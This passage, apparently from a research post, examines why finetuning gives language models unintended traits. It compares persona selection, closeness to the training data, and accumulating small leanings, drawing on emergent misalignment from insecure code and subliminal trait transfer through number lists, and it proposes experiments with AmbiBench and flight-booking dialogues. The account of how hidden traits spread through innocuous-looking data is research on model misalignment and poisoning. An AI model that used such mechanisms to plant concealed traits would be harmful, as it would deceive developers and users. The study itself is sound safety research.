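Li and colleagues conclude that finetuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. Their result is evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, which would presumably affect answers to prompts both close to and far from the training data. It is weaker evidence against the looser form of persona selection that Marks and colleagues defend, in which training shifts the balance between many characters. A character who gives treacherous advice but is otherwise normal would also produce worse answers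 on prompts similar to the training data. The average for the evil instruction also combines very different results, from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another.

Format had a large effect in their experiments. When they rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. The test questions are ordinary conversation, so the closeness of the training data to them explains why medical advice did less harm as code. But closeness also seems to predict that insecure code would do more harm as advice, when in fact it did less. The rewriting may have changed what the answers imply as well as how they look.

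Adding a random word fragment to the end of a test question could move the average harmfulness by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance predicted almost none of this change either. A more detailed measure, fitted to the finetuned model's scores on other prompts, did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But it requires finetuning the model first, so it can't serve as a warning before training.

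#### Small leanings that add up

The third explanation, called log-linearity, comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026). A training answer can slightly favour a trait it never mentions, in that a model told to have the trait would be a little more likely to give that answer. One such answer has little effect, but training on thousands that favour the same trait can give the model that trait. This would help explain subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's favourite animal from lists of numbers the other model wrote. No reader could see a preference for owls in a list of numbers, so neither the content of the lists nor the apparent character of their author does much to explain the result.

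Ye and colleagues provide limited evidence on this explanation. One of their four search methods relied on such leanings. It produced one dataset for each of the eight behaviours, and four of these datasets passed the final selection. Ye and colleagues note that Aden-Ali and colleagues designed the method for pairs of better and worse answers, not for the ordinary finetuning data used in this study.

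The three explanations overlap, and more than one could be right. Persona selection is most useful for explaining which trait a model acquires, and closeness for explaining where the trait appears. Tülu 3 uses a Python tool whenever a prompt contains LaTeX, which seems better explained by ordinary learning from coincidences in the data than by a persona.

### What ambiguous episodes might change

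It is unclear whether anyone has tested for side effects of this kind after finetuning on ambiguous episodes. Tamkin and colleagues tested their finetuned davinci on labelling sentences, which couldn't show whether it answers other questions differently. The nearest evidence is from symbol tuning, which made the smallest model less accurate on ordinary prompts, but this is a change in ability rather than character.

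None of the explanations gives much reason to expect AmbiBench's 272 prompts to make a model malicious or old-fashioned. They do point to other changes:

| Explanation | Likely side effect of ambiguous episodes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Little change in character, since a kind person and a cruel one would give the same letters | Finetune on the same episodes with careless or deliberately wrong letters, which should change more |
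| Closeness to the data | Changes mainly on prompts that look like the episodes, such as a bare letter where the user wanted a reason | Compare ordinary classification requests with open conversation |
| Small leanings that add up | Changes in whatever all the answers share, such as brevity | Finetune on the same episodes with full sentences as answers |

AmbiBench's random letters help under the third explanation. Suppose each of the 272 answers leans towards or away from some trait by the same small amount s, in a random direction. The leanings mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about s × √272, or 16s. If they all lean the same way, the sum is 272s. Every answer in AmbiBench is short and none asks a question, so a habit of guessing silently would build up, while a preference for animals or churches would mostly cancel out.

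Episodes about people could have larger side effects. In the flight-booking experiment, the Bayesian Assistant and the altered oracle were wrong about equally often, but only the oracle's mistakes were random. If persona selection is right, a model trained on the random mistakes should become more careless in unrelated conversations too, because it has learned to imitate someone who gets things wrong for no reason. If side effects depend on closeness to the data instead, both sets of dialogues should produce much the same ones, since their prompts are so similar. Qiu and colleagues' design already includes both sets, so testing this would only require asking the finetuned models about something other than flights.

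Researchers could check for side effects of ambiguity by comparing a model finetuned on ambiguous episodes with one finetuned on AmbiBench's unambiguous control prompts. Comparing it with the original model wouldn't show which changes come from the ambiguity rather than from finetuning itself. They would need about 770 answers from each model, or roughly ten answers to each of 80 questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some bad behaviour from 1% to 3%. They should also finetune each version several times with different random seeds, because some side effects don't recur when finetuning is repeated on the same data.
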